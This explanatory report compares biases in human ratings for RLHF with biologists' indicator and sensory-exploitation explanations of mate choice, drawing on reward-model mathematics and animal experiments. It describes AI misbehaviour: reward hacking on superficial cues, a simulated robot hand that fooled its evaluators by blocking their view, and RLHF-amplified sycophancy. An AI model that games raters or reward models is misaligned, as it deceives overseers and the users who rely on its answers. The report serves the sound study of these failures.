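# Why human raters prefer outputs that are not better: indicator and sensory-exploitation explanations

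## The two explanations, and how human ratings train a model

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Any errors in their comparisons therefore carry over into training. Suppose someone asks which planet is closest to Earth on average. One answer correctly says, in a single line, that it is Mercury. The other says it is certainly Venus, lists the planets in order from the Sun, and adds that Venus passes about 40 million kilometres from Earth, closer than any other planet. The rater picks the second answer, which is wrong even though its supporting facts are true.

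The rater may have assumed, without quite noticing, that someone who can recite orbital distances probably knows astronomy, or may just have found the second answer more agreeable to read. Biologists who study how animals choose mates have long debated a similar pair of explanations. Some preferences exist because the preferred trait indicates quality. Others are by-products of how the chooser perceives, and signallers exploit them. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the ratings. A rater who takes detail as evidence of knowledge should change their mind on learning that the answer is wrong about Venus, but one who enjoys the detail may go on enjoying it.

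The planets example is invented, but the pattern also occurs in practice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, gathers earlier findings that models built to imitate human judgement favour longer responses, that people judge assertive responses more factual than they are, and that people prefer responses that agree with them. In this report, the *quality* of an answer is what the rating should measure, here correctness, and a *cue* is any visible feature that affects the rating, such as length or a confident tone.

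### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against that reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, known online as the RLHF Book, gives figures for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI first taught a base model to answer questions, using about 10,000 examples. It then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

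In the feedback stage, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. Anthropic's early work used eight grades with no option for a tie and then, as Lambert notes, reduced them to a binary signal for training. A rater who struggled over Mercury and Venus therefore leaves the same record as one who did not. The record also shows only which answer the rater preferred, and both may be wrong. Looking up planetary distances takes longer than reading two answers, and developers often pay raters per example, which, Casper and colleagues point out, gives raters a reason to cut corners.

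The reward model is a language model with its output replaced by a single number, the score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ with scores *r*, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

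The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimise the average of −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected answer), the loss that Lambert derives from this formula. If the reward model at first scores Mercury one point above Venus, the rater's choice of Venus produces a loss of 1.31. Reversing the two scores reduces the loss to 0.31, so training raises Venus's score relative to Mercury's.

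This loss includes neither the correctness of an answer nor the rater's reasons for choosing it. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 70 per cent of the time, the score gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in favour of the longer answer, whether they took length for thoroughness or just liked it. Casper and colleagues class the resulting difference between what is good and what people rate highly as a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning that developers could overcome it only with a method that is no longer RLHF.

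The third process trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name *policy*. The policy receives a prompt and writes a whole answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

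The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that it grows large where the policy puts substantial probability on text that the starting model rated as unlikely. The developer sets β, and lowering it lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise its score. The penalty depends only on the size of the drift, so it is the same for a drift towards padded answers as for an equally large drift towards correct ones.

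*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the training pushes towards high-scoring outputs, and too much of it does harm. Lambert writes that the score is at best correlated with usefulness, and that under continued training the real objective first improves and then gets worse. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this by splitting a set of preference data in half, fitting a reward model to each half and training a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This method detects the quirks of a single reward model, but it would probably not detect the raters' own biases, because both halves of the data would share them.

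Best-of-N selection applies pressure without training the policy. The developer draws N answers to the same prompt, scores each with a reward model and keeps the highest. With four answers scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. In Lambert's account, rejection sampling is closely related, but the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the winning answers. Researchers often use best-of-N as a baseline because raising N increases the number of answers to select from and changes nothing else.

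Laboratories now train models on human ratings and also on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. The final training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mixes such tasks with scores from preference reward models. The RLHF Book describes preference training as mainly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A program could have checked the answer to the question about Mercury, but often no program can check advice, an explanation or a summary, so training on these depends more on raters' judgements.

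### Two explanations from mate choice

On the *indicator explanation*, a chooser prefers a trait because it has been a sign of quality. For example, a peacock that has survived to adulthood with an enormous train is probably agile and good at finding food, so a peahen that favours large trains tends to get a fitter father for her chicks. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper about AI and cooperation, summarises the claim from signalling theory that a wasteful display is credible because only an animal with resources to spare can produce it. On this explanation, raters favour long or assured answers because such answers have usually been better. *Cue validity* is how strongly a cue correlates with quality in a given set of outputs. The preference misleads raters once a writer or a machine can produce the cue without the quality.

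On the *sensory-exploitation explanation*, the preference is a by-product of how the chooser perceives or feels. Animals' senses and brains respond more strongly to some stimuli than to others for reasons unconnected with mates, and a signaller that happens to produce one of those stimuli benefits. Male túngara frogs, for example, can add a low note to their mating call. Biologists who favour this explanation trace the females' liking for the note to the tuning of the frog's ear, and think the note need not reveal anything about the male. The underlying tendency in the chooser is called a *receiver bias*. In a rater, it might be a liking for prose that is easy to read, or for hearing one's own opinion repeated. *Processing Bias* (2019), a review, extends the idea beyond the sense organs to the efficiency with which animals process information, which makes it easier to apply to text.

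Either kind of preference can be triggered by a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one on which the response was formed. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples will choose to sit on a bright blue dummy egg with black polka dots, so large that they keep sliding off it. Preferring bigger, bluer eggs presumably did no harm among real eggs, and nothing in the nest set an upper limit on the preference. The birds' choice of the dummy therefore doesn't prove sensory exploitation, because a response that began as a sound use of information can go just as wrong when the stimulus is outside the range in which the information held.

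### Signallers and receivers in RLHF

Carried over to RLHF, the signaller is the policy, the signal is the cue and the receiver is the rater. Between them stands a second receiver that the frogs do not have. Raters' choices train the reward model, and the reward model then scores great numbers of answers that no rater ever reads. A feature can spread through a policy's outputs because raters favoured it, or because the reward model gives it a high score that no rater would have given. (The reward model has no senses and enjoys nothing, so "preference" in its case means only a higher number.)

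Machine-learning researchers call what the signaller does *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in its most common form a policy amplifies superficial traits that correlate with high scores but don't cause success at the task, because producing them is easier than improving the underlying reasoning. This account describes the policy's side well, but it applies equally whether raters took the trait as evidence or enjoyed it. The biologists' distinction separates those two cases.

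Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, and the viewers could not tell the difference. The indicator explanation fits this case better than sensory exploitation, though the two are easy to confuse here because the trick depends on what people can see. The viewers did not prefer to see a hand in front of an object for its own sake. They took the overlap as evidence of a grasp, which it usually is, and the policy learned to produce that overlap without grasping the object.

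Raters also differ from peahens in two ways that weaken the analogy. A peahen inherits her preference from females whose choices led to surviving offspring, which is why biologists can expect it to track quality. Raters do not inherit their tastes from successful raters, so a cue that "has tracked quality" in the indicator explanation must have done so in the rater's own reading and schooling, or in habits picked up from other people. This gives less assurance that the cue tracks quality than inheritance does. The second difference is that raters usually face no consequences for a bad choice. A peahen with a poor mate has weaker chicks, so selection acts against careless choosing. The rater who picked Venus moves on to the next pair, and any correction has to come from the developer, who can change the instructions, the pay or the raters.

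The signaller's side differs too. A successful frog call spreads because the males that make it leave more sons. Gradient training adjusts the parameters of one model in small steps, with no population of rivals, a difference noted in the forum post *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* The post discusses the biologist Ronald Fisher's idea of runaway selection, in which females that prefer large tails have large-tailed sons, the next generation of females prefers those sons, and the trait and the preference strengthen each other. It compares this with gradient hacking, in which a trained system with a goal of its own would steer the process that trains it, and concludes that the two are different because no agent directs the runaway. RLHF also lacks the changing preference in Fisher's loop. In the standard recipe, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, and raters'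 tastes are not passed down along with the policy's habits. Exaggeration in a language model therefore needs another mechanism, and selection for high scores from a fixed reward model is enough to produce it.

### Earlier uses of the idea for AI

The fullest attempt to put supernormal stimuli into a machine-learning experiment is a simulation in *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023). An agent in a grid world tries to meet five levels of need, from shelter to self-actualisation, by going to whichever source is most salient. In the supportive version, a source's salience matches how well it meets the need. The adversarial version adds sources of "belonging" that are highly salient but barely satisfying. The agent spent longer on these and met fewer of its needs overall. When an optimiser redesigned a supportive world to maximise engagement, engagement and wellbeing rose together for a while before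 the search settled on many salient, unsatisfying sources.

That rise and fall resembles the over-optimisation seen in RLHF. But Lehman built the agent's attraction to salience into the program, and describes the result as intuitive given the assumptions. The simulation shows what an optimiser does when a receiver has a bias, but cannot show whether raters have one.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, place mate choice, school testing and AI in one scheme, in which a regulator pursues a goal by selecting agents on an imperfect proxy. They argue that such selection always creates pressure for the proxy to drift from the goal. In their table, the choosing sex is the regulator and the sexual signal is the proxy. None of the table's AI entries concerns people who rate answers, and the scheme does not depend on why a regulator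 responds to its proxy. *Undermining Mental Proof* uses only the costly-signal half of the biology, to examine what happens when AI makes evidence of mental effort easy to produce.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) comes closest to the receiver's side. It proposes that changes in a rater's state during the work measurably affect the learned preferences. It offers predictions and an audit plan, but testing the most direct prediction requires data on individual raters, which the companies do not share. No published study appears to have tested the biologists' distinction on raters, so for now, attributing a particular rater preference to either explanation means inferring it from experiments run for other purposes.

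## Fish, frogs and birds: how biologists test the two explanations

Biologists have to infer why an animal prefers one mate to another from how the animal responds when they alter a male's tail, colour or call, and from whether related species respond in the same way. Several of their best-known results looked decisive at first but later turned out to fit more than one explanation, which matters for anyone applying the same reasoning to raters.

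### Two families of explanation, and Fisher's runaway

Indicator explanations differ in who gains from the preference. In *direct-benefit* explanations, the chooser gains because, for example, a male with the preferred trait holds a better territory or is less likely to infect her. In *good-genes* explanations, her offspring gain because they inherit genes for survival or fertility from such a male. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, call direct-benefit models the least controversial. Biologists still disagree about whether ornaments usually correlate with good genes strongly enough to drive the evolution of a preference.

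Either way, the trait has to stay informative even though every male would attract more females by displaying it. The usual explanation is that display harms a weak male more than a strong one. Suppose an extra centimetre of tail brings any male two more offspring, but the added risk makes a strong male lose one and a weak male lose three. Strong males then grow the extra centimetre, weak males do not, and a female can tell them apart by their tails. If every male lost only one offspring, they would all grow it and females could not use tail length to tell strong males from weak ones.

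The biases behind sensory exploitation often come from selection for some other purpose, such as finding food. The male water mite *Neumania papillator* trembles his legs near a female, and the vibrations resemble those of the small animals she ambushes. She turns and grabs him. Heather Proctor, who studied these mites in the early 1990s, found that hungry females responded more than well-fed ones, as expected if they were hunting. Biologists call such a signal a *sensory trap*. Other receiver biases are not tied to a particular thing such as prey, and come from how nerves and sense organs work in general. A preference for things that are easy to process, which matters later for fluent answers, would be one of these.

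Fisher's runaway process doesn't fit neatly into either family of explanations. Fisher sketched it in 1930, and Russell Lande turned it into a genetic model in 1981, as Kokko, Jennions and Brooks (2006) recount in *Unifying and Testing Models of Sexual Selection*. The only benefit to a choosy female is attractive sons, so the ornament is informative only about attractiveness. Henshaw and colleagues simulated arbitrary ornaments like these alongside ornaments that depended on a male's quality. Females largely stopped comparing males once searching carried a slight penalty if all the ornaments were arbitrary, but kept searching at penalties a hundred times higher if the ornaments depended on quality. With both kinds present, arbitrary ornaments spread too, because females who were already comparing many males could also choose by those ornaments without any extra penalty.

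### Swords on fish that never had them

Male swordtails, small freshwater fish of the genus *Xiphophorus*, have a long coloured extension of the tail fin called a sword, and females prefer males that have one. In the 1990s Alexandra Basolo fitted plastic swords to males of related species that lack them and found that females stayed longer near the males with coloured swords. *Shared Preferences for Visual Traits*, a study of features that attract both predators and mates, reports that two swordless fish, the platyfish and *Priapella olmecae*, have the preference, and that their ancestors split from those of the swordtails before the sword evolved. If the preference is older than the sword, what swords revealed about males cannot be the reason it evolved.

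Basolo and John Endler later set out four things a biologist must show before attributing a male trait to a pre-existing bias, listed in *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference* (Rodd, Hughes and colleagues, 2002). Females must choose mates by the trait, the species' ancestors must have lacked it or had only a primitive form, the preference must go back to those ancestors, and a bias in the senses or brain must match the direction of the preference. Biologists dispute whether females must still choose by the trait today. Stephenson and Ramirez Bautista (2012) point out that a preference very harmful to females may survive only weakly in the species where males evolved the trait. The exploitation itself would then have weakened the preference that biologists look for as evidence.

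Female swordtails' preference for swords may have weakened after males began to exploit it. Basolo (1998), in *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, found a stronger preference in the swordless *Priapella olmecae* than in the green swordtail, *Xiphophorus helleri*. The difference could also have arisen because the preference grew in *Priapella* for unrelated reasons. Either way, the bias is not a fixed feature of how these fish see.

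In *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri*, Rosenthal and Evans (1998) showed female swordtails images of males with and without the sword. The females' preference for the sword disappeared when the swordless male was enlarged to make up for the missing length. Females may therefore prefer big males rather than swords as such, and a sword makes a male look bigger using fewer resources than growing a bigger body would.

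The preference in swordless species could therefore still be an indicator preference. Females may have benefited from choosing large males, through direct benefits or good genes, long before any male had a sword. The sword would then imitate large size while taking less to produce. The behaviour of males does not settle the question either. Basolo and Delaney (2001), in *Male biases for male characteristics in females*, found that male *Priapella* also favour partners with swords. This looks like a perceptual quirk shared by both sexes, but males have their own reason to prefer large partners, because larger female fish usually carry more eggs.

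### The frog's added note

The túngara frog's call begins with a falling whine, which is enough for a female to recognise a male of her species. Males can add a low note called a chuck. BioAcoustica's *Physalaemus pustulosus* reports that in choice experiments with synthetic calls, females were five times more likely to choose a whine with a chuck than a plain whine.

Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand based their explanation of the preference on two pieces of evidence. The first was the tuning of the inner ear, which has separate organs for low and high frequencies. The whine stimulates mainly the low-frequency organ. The chuck has a low base pitch, but its energy lies at higher frequencies, so it stimulates the other organ. A call with both parts therefore excites more of the ear. The second came from a related species, *Engystomops coloradorum*, whose males never produce chucks. When the researchers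 added three chucks from túngara males to this species' calls, its females preferred the altered calls. This suggested that the common ancestor of the two species already had the preference and that túngara males later evolved a sound that exploited it.

That inference about the ancestor rested on preference data from only two species in the genus. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, tested three species that lack the chuck, including *E. coloradorum* again. Ron placed each wild-caught female midway between two speakers, one playing the call of a male of her own species and the other playing the same call with a chuck added at the end. Ron then combined the results with those of earlier experiments and used a family tree built from DNA to estimate which ancestors probably had the preference.

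With more species on the tree, both the chuck and the preference for it appeared to have arisen several times among close relatives and to have evolved together, as runaway selection or good genes would predict. Ron found no support for the earlier accounts of sensory exploitation in these frogs. The experiments also indicated that a call that stimulates the ear more is not always more attractive, so an explanation of the preference must include how the brain processes the sound as well as the anatomy of the ear.

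Ron's main analysis counted a species as having the preference only if the females' choices differed significantly from chance. With 20 females, at least 15 would have to choose the chuck, so the analysis could easily miss a real but moderate preference. Ron therefore also reconstructed the preference as a proportion, which avoids the cut-off. The sample still covered only half the species in the genus. The case for a bias older than the chuck is much weaker than it once looked, although females may still prefer some features of the call for reasons unrelated to the male.

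### Guppies and orange fruit

Female guppies in many populations prefer males with larger or more intensely orange spots. The indicator explanation fits this preference well. The orange comes from carotenoids, pigments that a guppy must eat, and its intensity also depends on how many parasites the male carries, so a bright male is probably healthy and good at finding food.

Rodd and colleagues noticed, however, that guppies of both sexes rush to eat orange fruit that falls into Trinidad's streams. They suspected that the preference for orange began with food. To test this, they put small painted discs on the stream bed, one colour at a time, and counted the fish's pecks at each. Adult females pecked the orange disc 117 times and the red one 68 times, but the black, green and yellow discs only 13 times in total. Of the males' 91 pecks, 88 were at orange or red. The test involved no mates,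 and female guppies have no orange spots for males to prefer.

The researchers then compared laboratory-bred descendants of wild fish from six populations. These descendants were raised on food that would not have taught them to associate orange with a meal. The researchers measured how strongly females in each population preferred males reared on carotenoid-rich diets. The rate at which females pecked orange discs accounted for 94 per cent of the differences between populations in this preference, and even the males' pecking rate accounted for 74 per cent.

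The 94 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on only three independent comparisons. The six populations came in pairs from three rivers, and the analysis compared each population with the average for its river, so if one of a pair was above the average, the other had to be below it. Another observation supports the food explanation more directly. Females from a stream called Tripp Trace apparently have no preference for orange males but still peck at orange discs. If the attraction to orange objects were a side effect of mate choice, these females should not have it.

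The indicator explanation predicts that females' preference for orange should vary with how scarce carotenoids are in each place, but Rodd and colleagues cite work by Gregory Grether in which it did not. An orange spot is informative about the male, and females prefer it, but the preference probably did not arise because of that information. Evidence that a cue tracks quality is therefore not enough to show that choosers like it for that reason.

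### What would count as a test

By the early 2000s biologists were using "sensory bias" for two different claims. One is that males evolve signals that stimulate females' senses. This could be true whatever produced the females' preference, because even an honest signal has to be noticeable. The other is that the preference itself evolved for reasons other than choosing mates. In *Sensory Bias as an Explanation for the Evolution of Mate Preferences* (2005), Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis confined the term to this second claim. They defined a sensory bias as a preference shaped by selection outside mating, with little effect from selection on mate choice.

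They put the rival explanations into one genetic framework, which Kokko and colleagues also use. It expresses the change in the average values of a set of traits over one generation as

$$\Delta \mathbf{z} = \mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \mathbf{u}.$$

Here **β** records how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, **G** records how much each trait varies genetically and how far the traits vary together, and **u** is the change due to mutation. Take a female preference *p*, a male ornament *t*, general quality *q* and the response to food *f*. The line of the equation for the preference is then

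$$\Delta p = G_{pp}\beta_p + G_{pt}\beta_t + G_{pq}\beta_q + G_{pf}\beta_f + u_p.$$

Direct benefits change the preference through *G*ₚₚ*β*ₚ, because females with the preference do better themselves. Runaway selection acts through *G*ₚₜ*β*ₜ, because genes for the preference are inherited with genes for the preferred ornament. Good genes act through *G*ₚ_q_*β*_q_, and a bias that began with food acts through *G*ₚ_f_*β*_f_. If *G*ₚ_f_ is 0.2 and *β*_f_ is 0.5, the preference rises by 0.1 in a generation even though no female gains anything from her choice of mate.

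The equation does not depend on whether the preference or the ornament appeared first, so Fuller, Houle and Travis argue that a preference older than the trait does not decide between the two explanations. Females of a swordless species may respond to a sword as extra body length, and selection in mating may have favoured the preference for length. To test the explanations, biologists have to measure the equation's terms by finding out how much females gain or lose through their choice of mates, whether the same genes affect responses to food and to males, and whether selection on feeding alone changes mating preferences.

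A preference can also arise by chance before the trait it favours exists. In simulations by Henshaw and colleagues, preferences for ornaments that no male yet had drifted at random, because selection could not act on them, and some became strong. When a suitable ornament later appeared, females already favoured it. A biologist comparing species would find that the preference was older than the trait, and might mistakenly attribute it to feeding or to the design of the eye.

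Fuller then used simulated neural networks to test the assumption that feeding and mating preferences change together. In *Testing the assumptions of the sensory bias model*, Fuller describes selecting networks for a preference for red food over yellow or blue food, then examining their preferences for red, yellow and blue males. *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (Fuller, 2009) reports that the resulting changes in mating preference were small and inconsistent, and did not stop the two preferences from evolving separately when selection acted on both. Real fish may be less flexible than the networks, which can represent "red food" and "red male" with different connections. In *Carotenoid availability affects the development of a colour-based mate preference*, Grether, Kolluru and colleagues (2005) describe guppies' preference for orange males and their attraction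 to orange objects as genetically linked.

Much of the dispute is about whether a preference lowers a female's fitness. If it brings no benefit in mating and leads females to worse males, selection should remove it, so its survival suggests that it is beneficial after all. Michael Ryan and Molly Cummings replied in *Perceptual Biases and Mate Choice* (2013) that perceptual biases need not reduce fitness. In the fiddler crab *Uca beebei*, one could even help. Some males build pillars of mud beside their burrows. Females crossing open ground tend to head for upright objects, where they can hide from predators, and so they approach the pillars. A female beside a pillar is safer than one in the open and has more time to inspect the male who built it. Kokko and colleagues distinguish having a preference, which may not reduce fitness, from spending time and energy comparing males, which usually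 does.

### When a trap becomes an honest signal

When exploitation does hurt the chooser, the relationship can change over time. The best evidence for this comes from the Goodeinae, a group of live-bearing fish from central Mexico. Males of several species have a yellow band at the end of the tail that looks like a wriggling larva when the tail moves. In *Evidence that sensory traps can evolve into honest signals*, Macías Garcia and Ramirez (2005) studied six species, ranging from those with no band to those with a very conspicuous one.

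Females of every species spent more time near a male with a conspicuous band, even when researchers had painted the band on. This included species whose males have no band, so the attraction seems to be older than the ornament. Fish also responded to the band as if it were food. Given a choice between a real damselfly larva and a banded tail, fish of the bandless species *Characodon audax* attacked the tail first and the larva only afterwards.

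Females in the species with more elaborate bands had largely stopped treating the band as food, but their sexual response to it was no weaker. Macías Garcia and Ramirez suggest that selection had separated two responses that began as one. A female who became less responsive to all yellow, wriggling things would also miss real larvae, so she would benefit from telling food and males apart. *Xenotoca variata* complicates this account because its females rarely bit the tails of their own males but did bite the more conspicuous tails of another species, which suggests that their threshold for biting had risen but the feeding response had not disappeared.

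A band is also a burden to the male. In outdoor ponds, males of the species with the most conspicuous bands had lost about 5 square millimetres of the tail's edge to damage, and females, who have no band, about 1.6. Males that had to regrow clipped fins lost weight roughly in proportion to the amount regrown, though this result was only just statistically significant. If healthy males can bear this burden more easily, a female can now learn something about a male from his band. The burden is well supported, but the band's honesty as a signal is still partly an inference, because the researchers did not show that females who chose well-banded males had better offspring. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, called it an intriguing possibility that cheats can become honest.

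The females' change of behaviour fits Göran Arnqvist's 2006 proposal that preferences derived from sensory biases should evolve once males exploit them, because the females' responses then have costs and benefits in mating. In the goodeids, the cost is partly lost food. In *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012) link the evolution of resistance to females confusing the ornament with prey. Resistance can also make the signal more extreme. In the *chase-away* model, females raise the threshold at which they respond, only males with stronger signals attract them, and the threshold rises again.

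The change can presumably run in the other direction too. If weak males could grow a band with little effort, the females' preference, which began as a trap and then became a source of information, would become a trap again. A preference can have a different explanation at each stage, and several may apply at once. In another set of simulations by Henshaw and colleagues, ornaments that depended more closely on quality evolved more often than otherwise identical ones, and so did ornaments that caught females' attention more strongly. More striking ornaments had this advantage even when all the ornaments depended on quality, so an informative signal still gains from being showy.

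### Giant eggs and striped rods

*Characodon audax* preferred an imitation larva to a real one, which makes the banded tail a supernormal stimulus. Ethologists had deliberately made such stimuli decades earlier. Gerard Baerends and colleagues placed pairs of dummy eggs on the rim of herring gulls' nests and noted which one the bird rolled in first. The gulls preferred larger eggs, even ones larger than any gull lays, and eggs with more speckles.

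The other classic case comes from herring gull chicks, which peck at the parent's bill. The bill is yellow with a red spot near the tip, and the parent responds to the pecking by bringing up food. Nikolaas Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed chicks various models and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with white bands near its end, which looked little like a gull, drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head.

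Textbooks later simplified the chick experiments. In Tinbergen's early tests of spot colour, a black spot did at least as well as the natural red one. Tinbergen suspected that the chicks had grown tired of the red-spotted model, which they had seen far more often than the others, and corrected the figures accordingly. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the tests in 2009 and found that chicks did favour red when they saw all the models equally often, so Tinbergen's suspicion was reasonable. Their experiment supports the preference for the natural colour but does not retest the striped rod.

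The rod and the giant egg, like the songbirds' polka-dotted egg, do not prove sensory exploitation. In nature, a red mark on a thin, moving object is an excellent guide to where a gull's food comes from, and a larger egg may well hold a healthier chick.

An animal can also learn, within its own lifetime, to respond most strongly to a signal more extreme than the one that was rewarded. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a green light of 550 nanometres, which brought food, and to ignore slightly yellower lights, which did not. In later tests the birds pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a greener light that had never brought them food. They had learned that the greener light brought food, and they extended this to lights greener than the one they had trained on. The pigeon's eye does not itself favour 540 nanometres, since birds trained only on the 550-nanometre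 light pecked most at that light. In the same way, a rater who has learned from good writing that fuller answers tend to be better could come to prefer an absurdly full one, without any prior fondness for length.

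## How selection on ratings exaggerates a feature, and how to tell the explanations apart

Training acts on patterns across thousands of comparisons, such as raters' preference for fuller answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how far such a pattern moves a policy. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is false, but their main result applies to any measurable feature of an answer.

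### What training does to a cue

RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the drift from the starting model, and this objective has an exact solution. Under the ideal policy, the probability of each answer is its probability under the starting model multiplied by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A larger value of *k* = 1/β means more optimisation pressure. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at *k* = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at *k* = 2.

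Now let *g* measure some feature of an answer, such as its length, or let it be 1 for answers that have the feature and 0 for the rest. The change in the average of *g* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{kr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{kr}\big]}.$$

Because the denominator is always positive, training increases a feature exactly when the feature covaries positively with the exponentiated reward *e*^(*kr*) among the starting model's answers. Suppose a fifth of those answers open with a confident assertion and score one point more than the others. Training raises their share to 40 per cent at *k* = 1, 65 per cent at *k* = 2 and 83 per cent at *k* = 3.

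A feature that the starting model never produces stays absent, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation can amplify biases but does not create them. A rare feature grows slowly at first. If only 1 per cent of the answers opened confidently, the share would be 2.7 per cent at *k* = 1 and 60 per cent at *k* = 5.

When the pressure *k* is small, the change is approximately *k* times the covariance between the feature and the reward itself. If the feature is either present or absent, training then adds it when answers with it score higher on average and removes it when they score lower. Under stronger pressure, exceptionally high scores matter more than averages, and the direction can reverse. Suppose every padded answer scores 1, while 1% of unpadded answers score 5 and the rest score 0. At *k* = 1, the average of *e*^(*kr*) is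 2.7 for padded answers and 2.5 for unpadded ones, so training adds padding. At *k* = 1.5, the averages are 4.5 and 19, so training removes it. A developer who measures the drift early in training may therefore predict the wrong direction for later training.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let *U* be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. An answer wins if it beats the other *N* − 1 candidates, which happens with probability *U*^(*N*−1), and the change in the feature is

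$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

If a fifth of the answers were confident and always outscored the rest, a confident answer would be selected 59 per cent of the time with four candidates and 97 per cent with sixteen. The formula for sampling is exact, but the formula for training assumes that the algorithm reaches the ideal policy, which real training only approximates.

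To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-*N* selection made agreement more common as *N* grew, and on the others less common, as the theory predicts. The reward models may have been responding to something other than agreement itself, because the model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions and the researchers did not control for differences in length or tone.

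If the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices perfectly, the difference in average score between answers with a feature and answers without it equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an answer with the feature to one without it. This average can favour one group even when the other wins more comparisons. Suppose nine in ten padded answers each beat an unpadded one 70 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Padded answers would win 63 per cent of comparisons overall and still have the lower average score.

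Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If both reasons led raters to make the same choices, the drift would be the same, and so would the penalty on agreement that the paper derives.

### Beyond the answers that raters judged

Strong selection pressure can make an answer common even if the starting model would have given it only once in a million attempts. Such answers may be longer or more confident than any the raters have compared, so the outcome depends on how the raters, and the reward model fitted to their choices, respond to answers outside the range they learned from.

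Hanson's pigeons pecked most at a light slightly greener than the one that had brought them food, an effect psychologists call *peak shift*. Lee and Livesey (2018) describe the usual explanation in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*. Each stimulus activates a range of overlapping units in the nervous system. Reward strengthens the units activated by the rewarded stimulus, and the absence of reward weakens those activated by the unrewarded one. Units between the two stimuli are both strengthened and weakened. Those on the far side of the rewarded stimulus are mostly strengthened, so the strongest response is to a stimulus slightly beyond the rewarded one.

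The same arithmetic can illustrate how a reader might respond to length after meeting good answers of 300 words and poor ones of 200. Let the good answers add a bell curve of height 1 centred on 300 words and the poor ones subtract a curve half as high centred on 200, both with a standard deviation of 100 words. The reader's response is then 0.70 at 300 words, peaks at about 0.74 near 330 and falls to 0.54 at 400. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, call such a preference for unusual stimuli "directional, but limited".

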